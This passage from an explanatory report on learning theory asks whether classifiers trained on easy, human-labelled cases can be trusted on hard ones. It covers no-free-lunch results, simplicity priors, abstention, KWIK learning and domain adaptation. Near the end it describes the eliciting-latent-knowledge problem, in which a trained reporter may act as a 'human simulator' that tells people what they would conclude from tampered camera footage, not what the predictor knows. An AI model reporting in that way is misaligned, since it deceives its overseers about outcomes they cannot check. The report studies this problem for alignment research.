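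Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer is that standard learning methods take more than data. Empirical risk minimization takes labelled examples and a set of allowed rules that the user chooses. Given enough examples, it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in that set. The same mathematics shows that a method that picks the allowed rule with the *most* mistakes on the training data ends up close to the worst rule in the set. So empirical risk minimization is better in a meaningful sense, even though neither method is better for every possible truth.

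This is a convincing defence of learning theory, but it helps less with hard cases. The guarantee assumes that all cases come independently from one source. It also gives no reason to trust the chosen set of rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that any justification for the set will rest on earlier assumptions that need justifying too, which eventually leads back to the old philosophical problem of why the past is a guide to the future.

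People usually justify a set of allowed rules by saying that rules of this kind worked on the last hundred problems, so they will probably work on the next one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the counting argument applies here as well. Each past problem can be treated as a labelled case in a larger problem, where the label is the whole true rule for that past problem. However many problems people have solved, the possibilities for the next one still split evenly among all conceivable rules.

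They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population is born with a fixed rule. Every day presents one input, and the creatures whose rules give the wrong answer die. If the first generation contains all conceivable rules in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They can do better only if the first generation already contains more of some rules than others, as it would if simple molecular machinery computed some functions more readily than others. As in Wolpert's theorem, the chance performance follows from assuming an equal start, and nobody has to accept that assumption. The argument does show that a record of success cannot be the first reason for preferring some rules, though it can be a good reason for someone who already has another reason to prefer them.

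### Odds in place of a guarantee

The opposing view is therefore at its best when it drops the guarantee and openly gives some rules more weight than others. Let each allowed rule $r$ start with a weight $w(r)$ that expresses how likely it is to be the true one. Labels eliminate some rules, and the rest keep their relative weights. The probability that the answer to a hard case $x$ is YES is then

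$$P(\text{YES at } x) = \frac{\text{total weight of the remaining rules that answer YES at } x}{\text{total weight of all remaining rules}}.$$

If all conceivable rules have equal weight, this probability is always one half, which is Mitchell's even split. If the weights are unequal, it can be close to 0 or 1 even though the remaining rules disagree. One commenter in the thread described a method of this kind that would be very confident near the labelled cases and less confident the further a case was from them. The commenter thought the paradoxes of repeated extension came from trusting the method's guesses as much as the original labels.

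Suppose the weights are excellent and the intended rule has a 99% chance of matching the classifier's answer on each of 1,000 hard cases, independently. The expected number of errors is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$. The chance of no errors at all is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. For a 99% chance of getting through all 1,000 cases without a mistake, the classifier would have to be right with a probability of about 99.999% on each.

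Whether ten errors in a thousand matter depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs would be happy with that rate, but the owner of a vault would lose the diamond the first time the system carried out a bad plan that the classifier had approved.

Errors are often not independent, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a classifier answers YES to 1,000 hard essays about astrology, and the only doubt is whether people meant "Is it about astrology?" or the odd question that adds "and written in child-level vocabulary". If the ordinary question has a probability of 99%, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 answers are right and a 1% chance that all of them are wrong. Each answer is still 99% likely to be right, and the expected number of errors is still ten, but the chance of no errors is 99%, compared with one in 23,000 if errors were independent. The average error rate is the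 same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs a long run without mistakes.

The 99% comes from the initial weights. If two settings supply the same evidence, no amount of labelling on the easy set can correct a bad choice of weights between them.

### Simplicity and natural concepts

The most popular source of unequal weights is simplicity. One exact version, *Solomonoff induction*, gives every possible computer program a weight that roughly halves with each extra bit of length. A rule that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. This deals well with artificial rivals. "About astrology, unless the essay contains a word from outside this list" adds a clause to "about astrology", and that clause takes extra bits in any ordinary programming language. Grue takes more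 bits to define than green for the same reason.

Simplicity also explains why the no-free-lunch average can look so discouraging. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of YES and NO have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. An average that counts every string equally is therefore dominated by patternless ones. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that patternless problems are extremely uncommon in practice. On their account, the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and neural networks have a bias that fits it. This is probably the best explanation of why learning works so often. But it is a generalisation from problems whose answers somebody could check, so extending it to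 hard cases requires another generalisation of the kind in dispute.

What counts as simple is harder to pin down than it looks. Ebtekar and colleagues ask about a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Almost everyone would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which gives 0. But

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

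where one keeps only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three examples equally well and gives 9. It is tempting to say that $f_1$ belongs to a small family of simple functions, the 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$. But $f_2$ belongs to a family of exactly the same size, $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. The bound on $m$ depends only on the number of rules, so it is the same for both families and offers no reason to choose the first.

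Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make this point about machine learning in general. The classical theorems give guarantees when the *set* of allowed rules is small or inflexible, and the guarantee for a small set is the same whether its rules are simple or very complicated. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single rule. A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since someone can always invent a code in which that rule is short. Using a small set has a drawback too, because simpler sets of rules generally mean stronger assumptions, according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026).

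The gap matters because modern neural networks do not have a small set of allowed rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of a standard collection of images with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. With the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones. Since they could fit random labels, they could also have fitted the real labels with a rule that is useless on new images. They didn't, so something in the training procedure must have favoured a better rule. Researchers often call this a preference for simplicity, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they are then using a name where they used to have a theorem. So even the cat-and-dog classifier, the best example in favour of the reply, relies on a preference whose success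 nobody has fully explained.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language and propose to measure it relative to the information the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify it. Their ideal predictor gives more weight to rules that are easy to obtain from that existing information. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if it contains information about the data that theirs lacks. The ideal predictor is impossible to compute, though they see some evidence that current AI systems approximate it.

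This result concerns a predictor that is told the right answer after each prediction. Suppose a simpler learner always gives the answer backed by the rules with more total weight. Each time it is wrong, the correction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule never loses its own weight, so if it started with a millionth of the total, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, however long the series. But on hard cases no correction arrives, so no rules are eliminated and the learner can keep making the same mistake forever. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, defends a related strategy, which follows whichever available methods have predicted best so far. He stresses that it does not depend on any particular initial weights, but it also requires feedback on how the predictions turned out.

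How much simplicity helps depends on the pair of settings. It counts heavily against the odd question about child-level vocabulary, because that rule contains an arbitrary extra clause. It barely helps with the sky-reader, who may have studied the planets or the clouds, since neither story is noticeably simpler. The lock on the display case may work or be broken, and both possibilities are ordinary and short to describe. In pairs like these, the uncertainty comes from a missing fact about the world, such as whether the lock works, and a preference for short rules cannot supply that fact.

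Defenders of extrapolation can appeal to *natural concepts* instead. On this view, the world contains real groupings, such as cats, diamonds and planets, and anyone who has to make predictions will come to use them. That would explain how one person can learn a concept from another after three examples, because both already divide the world in much the same way and only a few candidate concepts are left. The post's author conceded that this kind of learning is not very "black box". People can ask each other for reasons, try out borderline examples and notice a misunderstanding, which a training procedure that only receives labels from the easy set cannot do.

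The fact that some concepts are more natural than others is a good reason to expect a classifier not to learn grue, but more than one natural concept can fit the same labels. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both natural, and they can agree on every plan simple enough for people to label. They disagree when a thief tampers with the camera. A preference for simple rules may even favour the wrong concept. A commenter in the thread noted that a rule which correctly reports the diamond's location may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor, so a strict demand for simplicity could exclude it. A rule that judges only the picture might be a much shorter program.

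## The case for answering only where all remaining rules agree

A classifier could keep both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" as candidate rules, answer wherever they agree, and return "I don't know" wherever they differ. If a plan involves neither a fake diamond nor a tampered camera, the two rules give the same answer, so it makes no difference which of them people meant.

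The same policy works for any number of rules. A case is *settled* if all the remaining rules give the same answer to it, and *unsettled* otherwise. The policy is to answer the settled cases and abstain on the rest. A classifier that must never be wrong needs exactly this much caution, even though a single dissenting rule among a million is enough to block an answer.

### Settled cases and error-free answers

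Let $H$ be the set of allowed rules, leaving out any that the context excludes. Let $V$ be the set of remaining rules, which are the rules in $H$ that fit every label. Assume that the labels are correct and that the true rule $t$ is in $H$.

1. The true rule fits all the labels, because the labels are correct. So $t$ is in $V$.
2. Suppose $x$ is settled. Every rule in $V$ gives the same answer to $x$, and $t$ is one of those rules, so that answer is $t(x)$. A classifier that gives it cannot be wrong.
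3. Suppose $x$ is unsettled. Then $V$ contains a rule $r_1$ that answers YES and a rule $r_2$ that answers NO. Let A be a setting where $r_1$ is the true rule and B one where $r_2$ is. Both settings supply the same labels and context, but the correct answers to $x$ differ. By the two-settings proof, any answer to $x$ is wrong in A or in B, so a method that is never wrong must abstain.

A classifier can therefore answer only the settled cases with no risk of error. Abstaining on one of them gives up a correct answer without making the classifier any safer. If it answers an unsettled case, its answer is wrong under at least one remaining rule, though it may still be right under the true one. This all assumes that the true rule is among the allowed ones. Otherwise the remaining rules may all be wrong together, or there may be none left. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this problem for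 programs that imitate an expert.

In the water-sport example, six rules remain after four labelled days. All six answer YES for an unlabelled day that is sunny and warm, with normal humidity, strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast. According to *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, the learner can be as confident of this answer as if it had found the true rule. On a sunny, cold day with strong wind, two rules answer YES and four answer NO, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain despite the majority. The six rules agree on YES for 8 of the 96 possible days and on NO for 32, so the four labels settle 36 days that nobody labelled. The rules disagree on the other 56.

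The learner can answer on unlabelled days because the list of allowed rules is short. If all $2^{96}$ conceivable rules were allowed, the remaining rules would agree only on the four labelled days. The textbook describes the abstaining learner as a disguised form of deduction. A theorem-proving program given the labels and the statement "the true rule is among the allowed ones" would produce the same answers and abstain in the same cases. That statement is the only assumption the learner makes beyond the labels.

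This also resolves the dispute about repeated extension. Flint and colleagues imagined adding a classifier's correct answers to the labels and training again. But all the remaining rules already give the correct answer to a settled case, so adding that answer to the labels eliminates none of them, and a second round settles no new cases. A weaker method might find only some of the settled cases in each round, as the one that deleted blank spaces did, and its rounds could then be the steps of a long calculation. However long it runs, it cannot safely go beyond the cases that the original labels settled, unless people collect new evidence along the way.

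### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea is much older than the debate about ontology identification. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs with three possible outputs: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called a learning algorithm *reliable* if the program it produces is right whenever it outputs "Yes" or "No". An algorithm whose program always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required the algorithm to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability its program rarely outputs "I don't know" on cases from the source that supplied the training examples.

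One method keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, and answers only when all of them agree. It has been used to teach concepts too complicated to learn in one go, such as a simplified version of the American tax rule about who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into pieces like "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", and teaches one piece per lesson. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so a mistake in the first could cause errors in all the rest. To prevent this, the learner uses an example in a later lesson only if all its candidates for each earlier piece agree on that example. The finished program can classify ordinary relatives and answer "I don't know" for an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died.

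Later researchers took up the approach under names such as "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning", according to *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020). In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener used a strategy that picks any remaining rule, applies it to the cases where all remaining rules agree, and rejects the others. They proved that no strategy certain to make no errors can answer more cases.

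Their proof is the argument from two settings with one added step. They assume that the training cases and the later cases come from the same random source, so a disputed case might turn up in training and get a label. They therefore construct a source that nearly always produces the cases already labelled and occasionally produces the disputed one. Training may then miss the disputed case, and a rival strategy that answers it will sometimes be wrong. The added step is unnecessary when all the labels come from the easy set, because a hard case never turns up in training.

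The result counts against the common practice of discarding answers to which a classifier gives a low confidence score. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that setting a threshold on such scores is not the best strategy. A score can be low on a settled case, and then the user discards an answer that could not have been wrong. Linear classifiers separate YES from NO with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and normally abstain near the line. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved this method by abstaining only when a case is both near the line and unsettled.

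A classifier can check whether the remaining rules agree on a case without listing them all. It adds the case to the labeled examples as a YES and searches for an allowed rule that fits them all, then does the same with a NO. If both searches succeed, the remaining rules disagree. If only one succeeds, the label it used is correct. Both searches are quick for linear classifiers. For a neural network flexible enough to fit random labels, both would nearly always succeed, so the classifier would hardly ever answer.

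The argument does not depend on how often any case occurs, which matters a great deal when the hard cases look nothing like the easy ones. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) considered training and test cases from two regions that do not overlap. Many earlier theorems about average error give no guarantee in this setting. But an answer that all the remaining rules support is still correct, because its correctness does not depend on where the case came from.

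For example, suppose a vault plan is safe as long as the outer door stays open no longer than some unknown limit. The easy set contains plans that open the door for up to a minute, and people have labelled 20 seconds as safe and 50 seconds as unsafe. A plan that opens it for ten minutes is a hard case, far from both labels, but it is settled because every remaining limit makes it unsafe. A plan that opens it for 30 seconds is unsettled because it lies between the two labels, where the remaining limits disagree. A method that became less confident further from the labelled cases would wrongly be more confident about the 30-second plan than the ten-minute one.

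### The "knows what it knows" framework

So far the learner has received all its labels at the start. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that meets cases one at a time and receives a label only when it admits that it doesn't know the answer. The framework goes by the initials KWIK. In its simplest form, with exact labels, it works like this:

1. The learner knows the allowed rules. An opponent secretly chooses one of them as the true rule.
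2. The opponent presents a case, which may be as awkward as possible.
3. The learner either answers or says $\bot$.
4. If it answers, it must be right. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure.
5. If it says $\bot$, it receives the correct answer, and the opponent presents another case.

The learner must also output $\bot$ fewer times than a limit fixed in advance. The full definition allows a small error $\varepsilon$ in numerical answers and a small probability $\delta$ of a failed run, which the learner needs when its observations are noisy.

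It is useful to consider an opponent who picks the cases because, in many applications, the learner's own behaviour affects which cases it meets next. In the SmartVault, for example, the search for approved plans tends to turn up the classifier's mistakes. A KWIK learner can handle this because its guarantee holds for any sequence of cases.

The simplest KWIK method for a finite set of rules is the *enumeration algorithm*. It starts with all the allowed rules and checks each new case against those that remain. If they all give the same answer, the algorithm returns it. If they disagree, it outputs $\bot$, receives the label and removes every rule that gave a different answer. If no rules are left, the true rule was never among the allowed ones.

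Each $\bot$ removes at least one rule, because the rules disagreed and the label can match only one side. The true rule always survives. Starting from $|H|$ rules, the algorithm can therefore say $\bot$ at most

$$|H| - 1$$

times, and after that it answers everything correctly. This can be a high price for avoiding errors. With a million rules, the enumeration algorithm may abstain up to 999,999 times, where following the majority would cost at most 19 mistakes. For some sets of rules, no method can avoid a very large number of abstentions.

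### Fights in a bar

Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two are but wants to predict whether a given group of patrons will have a fight. With $n$ patrons there are $2^n$ possible groups but only $n(n-1)$ possible rules, one for each choice of troublemaker and peacemaker.

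With three patrons, there are eight groups and six rules. Suppose patrons 1 and 2 come in together and a fight breaks out. One of them must have started it, and the peacemaker must have been absent, so patron 3 is the peacemaker and two rules remain.

| Group | Patron 1 starts fights, 3 prevents them | Patron 2 starts fights, 3 prevents them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | no fight | no fight | no fight |
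| 1 | fight | no fight | $\bot$ |
| 2 | no fight | fight | $\bot$ |
| 3 | no fight | no fight | no fight |
| 1 and 2 | fight | fight | fight |
| 1 and 3 | no fight | no fight | no fight |
| 2 and 3 | no fight | no fight | no fight |
| 1, 2 and 3 | no fight | no fight | no fight |

The remaining rules agree on six of the eight groups, including all three patrons together, a group the owner has never seen. Two of the six were settled from the start, because an empty bar has no fights and a full one always includes the peacemaker. The single evening settled the other four. The two groups still open are patron 1 alone and patron 2 alone, and observing either one for an evening would settle both.

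The general bound allows up to five abstentions for six rules. Here no sequence of groups can cause more than four, because the first label always eliminates at least two rules. The advantage over memorising each group separately grows quickly with the number of patrons. Twenty patrons can form 1,048,576 groups, but there are only 380 rules, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

The bar example is also an analogy for the vault. Suppose people can label only groups of at most one patron, just as they could label only plans that use at most one actuator. They find that patron 1 fights when alone and the others do not, so patron 1 is the troublemaker and either 2 or 3 is the peacemaker. Of the four hard groups, "2 and 3" and "1, 2 and 3" are settled as peaceful, while "1 and 2" and "1 and 3" are unsettled. If YES means "this group is peaceful", a classifier that answers YES to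 the two settled hard groups is both conservative and helpful. Flint and colleagues doubted that any method could always be both. It is easy here because the owner already knows so much about how fights start. For the vault, people would need comparable knowledge of how actuators interact.

### A route that never gets corrected

The second example has infinitely many allowed rules. A program travels repeatedly from one side of a road network to the other and wants to find the cheapest of three routes. A list of three numbers describes each road, and the cost of a road is

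$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3,$$

where $[x_1, x_2, x_3]$ is the road's description. The program knows all the descriptions but not the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. On its first trip it takes the middle route and learns that a road described by $[1,1,1]$ costs 3 and one described by $[1,0,0]$ costs 1. The whole route costs 13.

These two costs settle some roads that the program has never used. For example, $[0,1,1]$ is the difference between the two descriptions it has seen, so whatever the weights are,

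$$\text{cost of } [0,1,1] = \text{cost of } [1,1,1] - \text{cost of } [1,0,0] = 3 - 1 = 2.$$

The program can't yet determine the cost of $[0,0,1]$. The weights $[1,2,0]$ and $[1,1,1]$ both fit everything it has observed, but the first gives this road a cost of 0 and the second gives it a cost of 1.

Suppose the program guesses the weights $[1,1,1]$, which look natural. It then estimates that the top route costs 14 and stays on the middle one, which costs 13. Under the true weights, $[1,2,0]$, the top route costs only 12. The program never corrects this error, because it keeps taking the middle route, where the cost always matches its prediction.

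A program that flags the cost of $[0,0,1]$ as undetermined can then find it. Li and colleagues suggest provisionally assuming that the cost is zero, which makes the top route look cheapest, so the program takes it. One trip supplies the missing weight. In a network where $d$ numbers describe each road, a program that works this way takes a route that isn't the cheapest at most $d$ times.

Abstention alone would not have helped here, because the improvement comes from obtaining the missing cost. A program that refused to use any road of unknown cost would also take the middle route forever, though it would at least register that a better route might exist.

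### NO, "I don't know" or a question

A KWIK learner is right whenever it answers because it answers only settled cases. The number of times it abstains is limited because it receives a label after every $\bot$. No label is available for a hard case, so a classifier that follows the same rule is still right whenever it answers, but its abstentions are no longer limited. If the same unsettled plan comes up a thousand times, the classifier abstains a thousand times and learns nothing. A system facing such a case can answer NO, abstain or ask for a label, and each of these is safe under different conditions.

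A conservative classifier answers NO when the remaining rules disagree. Find-S, a method in the water-sport textbook, always uses the narrowest rule that fits the YES labels. After the four labelled days, that rule is "sunny, warm and strong wind". It answers YES on the 8 days when all six remaining rules do, and NO on the other 88. The NO is certainly right on 32 of those days and is a default on the other 56. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* counts this default as an extra assumption, that every case is a NO unless something shows otherwise. If the friend enjoys every warm day, 40 of those 56 NOs are wrong.

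*Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) reviews two kinds of learning defined by Kalai and colleagues (2012). *Positive reliable* learning allows almost no wrong YES answers and, within that limit, tries to minimise wrong NOs. *Fully reliable* learning allows almost no wrong answers of either kind, but lets the classifier say "?" and tries to minimise how often it does. One can build a fully reliable classifier by combining one that avoids wrong YES answers with one that avoids wrong NOs. The combined classifier answers when the two agree and says "?" when they don't.

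Forty wrong NOs about a water sport make somebody miss 40 pleasant days. In the vault, a wrong NO is also tolerable most of the time, but the diamond can be in danger even if no plan is carried out. If the vault catches fire and the only plan that saves the diamond uses two actuators at once, a classifier that says NO whenever the remaining rules disagree will reject that plan, and the diamond will be lost. A default NO is safe only when people use the classifier in situations where a wrong NO does little harm.

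Someone may also mistake a default for a finding. When a team trains a new classifier on the old one's answers, each default NO becomes a label, possibly a wrong one. If the old classifier had output $\bot$ instead, the team would have known to leave those cases out.

Abstention avoids this confusion, but the system still needs a fallback for when the classifier abstains. An autopilot that disengages in mid-flight, for example, needs a pilot who is ready to take over. In the vault with two actuators, the fallback could be to keep both doors shut. That is a good choice because it is an easy case, which people have labelled safe. If the fallback were another unsettled plan, abstaining would only replace one unknown risk with another. Even a safe fallback can be expensive, as it is for the program that stays on the middle route and pays 13 instead of 12 on every trip.

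When somebody can supply a label, asking for one is the most attractive response. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, explains the idea with an old parable. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does very well, but then someone notices that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The network has learned to recognise the weather. A KWIK learner would keep both "it depends on the tank" and "it depends on the brightness" as remaining rules. These rules disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would output $\bot$ and a person would label the picture.

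This works because anyone who knows tanks can recognise an American one in sunshine, and the picture had no label only because nobody had been asked for one. Questions are less useful for hard cases, which people may be unable to label. A label eliminates rules only if the remaining rules disagree about that case. Ideally they split evenly and each answer removes half of them, so three well-chosen questions would be enough for the six water-sport rules. But once people have labelled the whole easy set, the remaining rules all agree on it, and only labels for hard cases can eliminate more. Asking can then help only if people are able to label some cases outside the easy set.

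A learner can also ask about part of a case. Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps a separate list of candidates for each piece of a concept, so it can tell which piece led to the "I don't know" and ask the teacher for more help with that piece. People who cannot judge a plan that opens both doors may still be able to answer a question about the lock on the display case.

The program on the road network tries the unknown road without asking anyone. This is reasonable when a bad guess means one bad trip, but nobody would carry out a plan just to find out whether it loses the diamond. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies problems like this, where some mistakes are permanent. Its learner starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and asks a mentor for help instead of experimenting. Under the paper's assumptions, this is enough to guarantee good results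 and avoid catastrophe, but it requires a mentor who knows what to do.

Tests of current AI agents often treat asking as a kind of abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents based on large language models hold back when they should, for instance when a user's request doesn't specify which patient, order or flight it concerns. An agent passes if it asks for the missing detail before doing anything important, or if it says that it cannot go on. It fails if it silently picks an option, or if it acts first and mentions its doubts afterwards. There is little reason to separate asking from abstaining in these tasks, because the user knows which flight they meant and can say so. But if a classifier asks whether the diamond will survive a plan that nobody can follow, no one can tell it, so it still needs a safe fallback.

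## Whether extra context can settle the hard cases

The two-settings proof holds the context fixed. New information that would differ between A and B makes it possible to tell them apart, as the parish record would for the sky-reader. Someone who accepts the proof can therefore still try to extend a classifier beyond the easy set by giving it more context. Unlabelled hard cases are the easiest addition, because anyone can collect essays with a large vocabulary. A more ambitious addition is access to the inner workings of a good predictive model, whose calculations may already contain the answer.

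### What unlabelled hard cases can show

Unlabelled cases sometimes contain information that settles a hard case. For instance, another essay in the collection might explain what sky-readers did. But no collection of unlabelled essays can show whether people meant "Is it about astrology?" or the odd question "Is it about astrology and written in child-level vocabulary?", because the essays would be the same either way.

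Learning theorists study a simpler version of the problem, *domain adaptation*, in which each case is a point with no content to read. A *source distribution* $Q$ produces the cases used to train the classifier, and a *target distribution* $P$ produces the cases it is later used on. For a spam filter, $Q$ might be one person's email and $P$ another's. The learner receives labelled cases from $Q$ and unlabelled cases from $P$, and is judged by its error on $P$. In this report, $Q$ produces the easy cases and $P$ produces the hard ones.

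Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

- *Covariate shift*: a case has the same answer in training and in use, so $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$. Only the frequencies of the cases change.
- *Small distance*: $P$ and $Q$ give nearly the same probability to every region where two allowed rules disagree. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference $|Q(A) - P(A)|$ over all such regions $A$.
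- *A good joint rule*: some allowed rule makes few errors on both distributions. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_Q(r) + \mathrm{err}_P(r)$ for any allowed rule $r$.

Covariate shift sounds like a substantial assumption, but it holds automatically here, since every case has one correct answer wherever it comes from. The other two assumptions do more. An earlier theorem states that every allowed rule $r$ satisfies

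$$|\mathrm{err}_P(r) - \mathrm{err}_Q(r)| \leq \lambda + d.$$

If $\lambda$ and $d$ are both small, any allowed rule that does well in training also does well in use. Ben-David and colleagues showed that one of these two assumptions alone is not enough, even for a learner that studies the unlabelled cases before choosing its rule.

### Odd and even points

Their simplest example uses points on a line between 0 and 1. Each allowed rule has a threshold $t$ and answers 1 for points below $t$ and 0 for all others. The training cases are the odd multiples of a small number $\xi$ ($\xi, 3\xi, 5\xi$ and so on), all labeled 0. The cases the classifier meets in use are the even multiples ($0, 2\xi, 4\xi$ and so on), and their correct answer is always 1.

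Suppose there are 1,000 points of each kind. Two thresholds disagree only about the points between them, and any stretch of the line contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. So $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most 1/1,000 on every such stretch, which makes $d$ 0.002 and the two sets of cases almost the same by this measure.

Any threshold at or below $\xi$ fits all the training labels. Such a threshold gives the label 0 to every even multiple except perhaps the point 0 itself, so it is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 cases in use. A threshold of 1 would be right on all the cases in use, but wrong on all the training cases. No threshold does well on both, and $\lambda$ is 0.999.

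Abstaining when the remaining rules disagree would not help either, because the thresholds that fit the training labels all agree on 999 of the cases in use and are wrong on every one of them. Realizability fails here because the true rule is 0 on odd multiples and 1 on even ones, which is not a threshold.

One might blame the learner for using thresholds, but no other learner can guarantee success here. Let $g$ be the labelling just described, and let $g'$ give every point the label 0. Both produce the same training labels and the same unlabelled cases, so the learner returns the same rule under both. For each even multiple, that rule is right under exactly one of the two labellings. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

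$$\mathrm{err}_g + \mathrm{err}_{g'} = 1,$$

and at least one of them is one half or more. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem allows for the randomness of the samples. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling under which the error is at least one half with a probability of at least one half. Covariate shift and a small distance are therefore not enough without a good joint rule.

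This applies the two-settings proof to many cases at once, so a learner can be wrong on half of all the cases it classifies in use.

### Re-weighting the training cases

Many domain adaptation methods use the unlabelled cases for *re-weighting*. They give more weight to training cases that resemble the cases in use, then choose the rule with the lowest weighted error. This sometimes works very well.

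Suppose the training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. The allowed rules are thresholds, as before. A threshold of 0.7 is the best for training, since it is wrong only above 0.9, on 10% of the cases. A threshold of 1 is wrong on 20%. Now suppose that all the cases in use lie between 0.9 and 1. Re-weighting puts nearly all the weight on the training cases in that stretch, where the labels are 1, and so it chooses a threshold close to 1. Whether this is wise depends on the correct answers in use:

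| Method | If the answers in use are all 1 | If the answers in use are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No re-weighting (threshold 0.7) | wrong on every case | right on every case |
| Re-weighting (threshold 1) | right on every case | wrong on every case |

The learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled cases in both columns, so it cannot tell whether re-weighting will rescue it or ruin it.

The right-hand column violates covariate shift, because a point above 0.9 has the label 1 in training and the answer 0 in use. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by placing only odd multiples of $\xi$ above 0.9 in training and only even ones in use, so no point has two answers. Both columns have a good joint rule, the threshold of 1 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Narrowing the stretches can make their training errors, 20% and 10% here, as small as one likes. This proves the other impossibility result,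 that covariate shift and a good joint rule are not enough if the distance is large.

### Why one of the assumptions stays untested

Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice, for people and animals as well as for machines. Their theorems show that its success depends on some relationship between training and use, and people can confirm only part of it from unlabelled cases. They can estimate $d$ by comparing the two sets of cases, but they need labels from use to estimate $\lambda$. In the example of the odd and even points, $\lambda$ is 0.999 under $g$ and zero under $g'$, though the unlabelled cases are identical.

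For easy and hard cases, even $d$ is often large. Suppose the allowed rules include both "about astrology" and the odd version that also requires child-level vocabulary. If a fifth of the hard essays are about astrology, the two rules disagree with probability 0 in training and 0.2 in use, so $d$ is at least 0.4. The bound then allows an error of 40% on hard essays, even for a rule that is perfect on the easy ones. Removing the odd rule would reduce $d$, but the reason for removing it would have to come from outside the essays.

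In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions, including that a small set of allowed rules contains a perfect one for the cases in use. But they also found settings where most of these samples can be unlabelled cases from use, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

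For example, there might be $N$ possible cases, half with the answer YES and half with NO. Training cases are drawn from all of them, but the cases in use are drawn from only one half. The learner knows that all the cases in use have the same answer, but not which one. A single case that appears in both training and use reveals the answer for every case in use, because the learner has seen its label. With $m$ labelled draws from training and $n$ unlabelled draws from use, the expected number of such matches is $mn/N$. If there are a million cases, a thousand draws of each kind give one match on average, as do 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled draws. If there are a trillion cases, one match on average requires a million draws of each kind.

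Using unlabelled cases in place of labels this way requires an overlap between the cases in training and those in use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) discusses a common form of this assumption, a lower limit on the *weight ratio*. A ratio of at least one half, for example, means that every case turns up in training at least half as often as in use. Hard cases never turn up in training, so their ratio is zero, and no number of training draws will produce a match. Unlabelled cases can still help when people know of some other connection between the easy and hard cases, but the unlabelled cases cannot establish that connection by themselves.

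### A translator and a simulator

A predictive model's internals can contain much more than a set of unlabelled points. If only one of two vault plans keeps the diamond safe, the predictor's calculations can differ between them even when it predicts the same footage for both. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of training a reporter to give honest answers based on those calculations *eliciting latent knowledge*.

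"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the person each use a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others and probabilities describe how. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has one for the contents of each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters.

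- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

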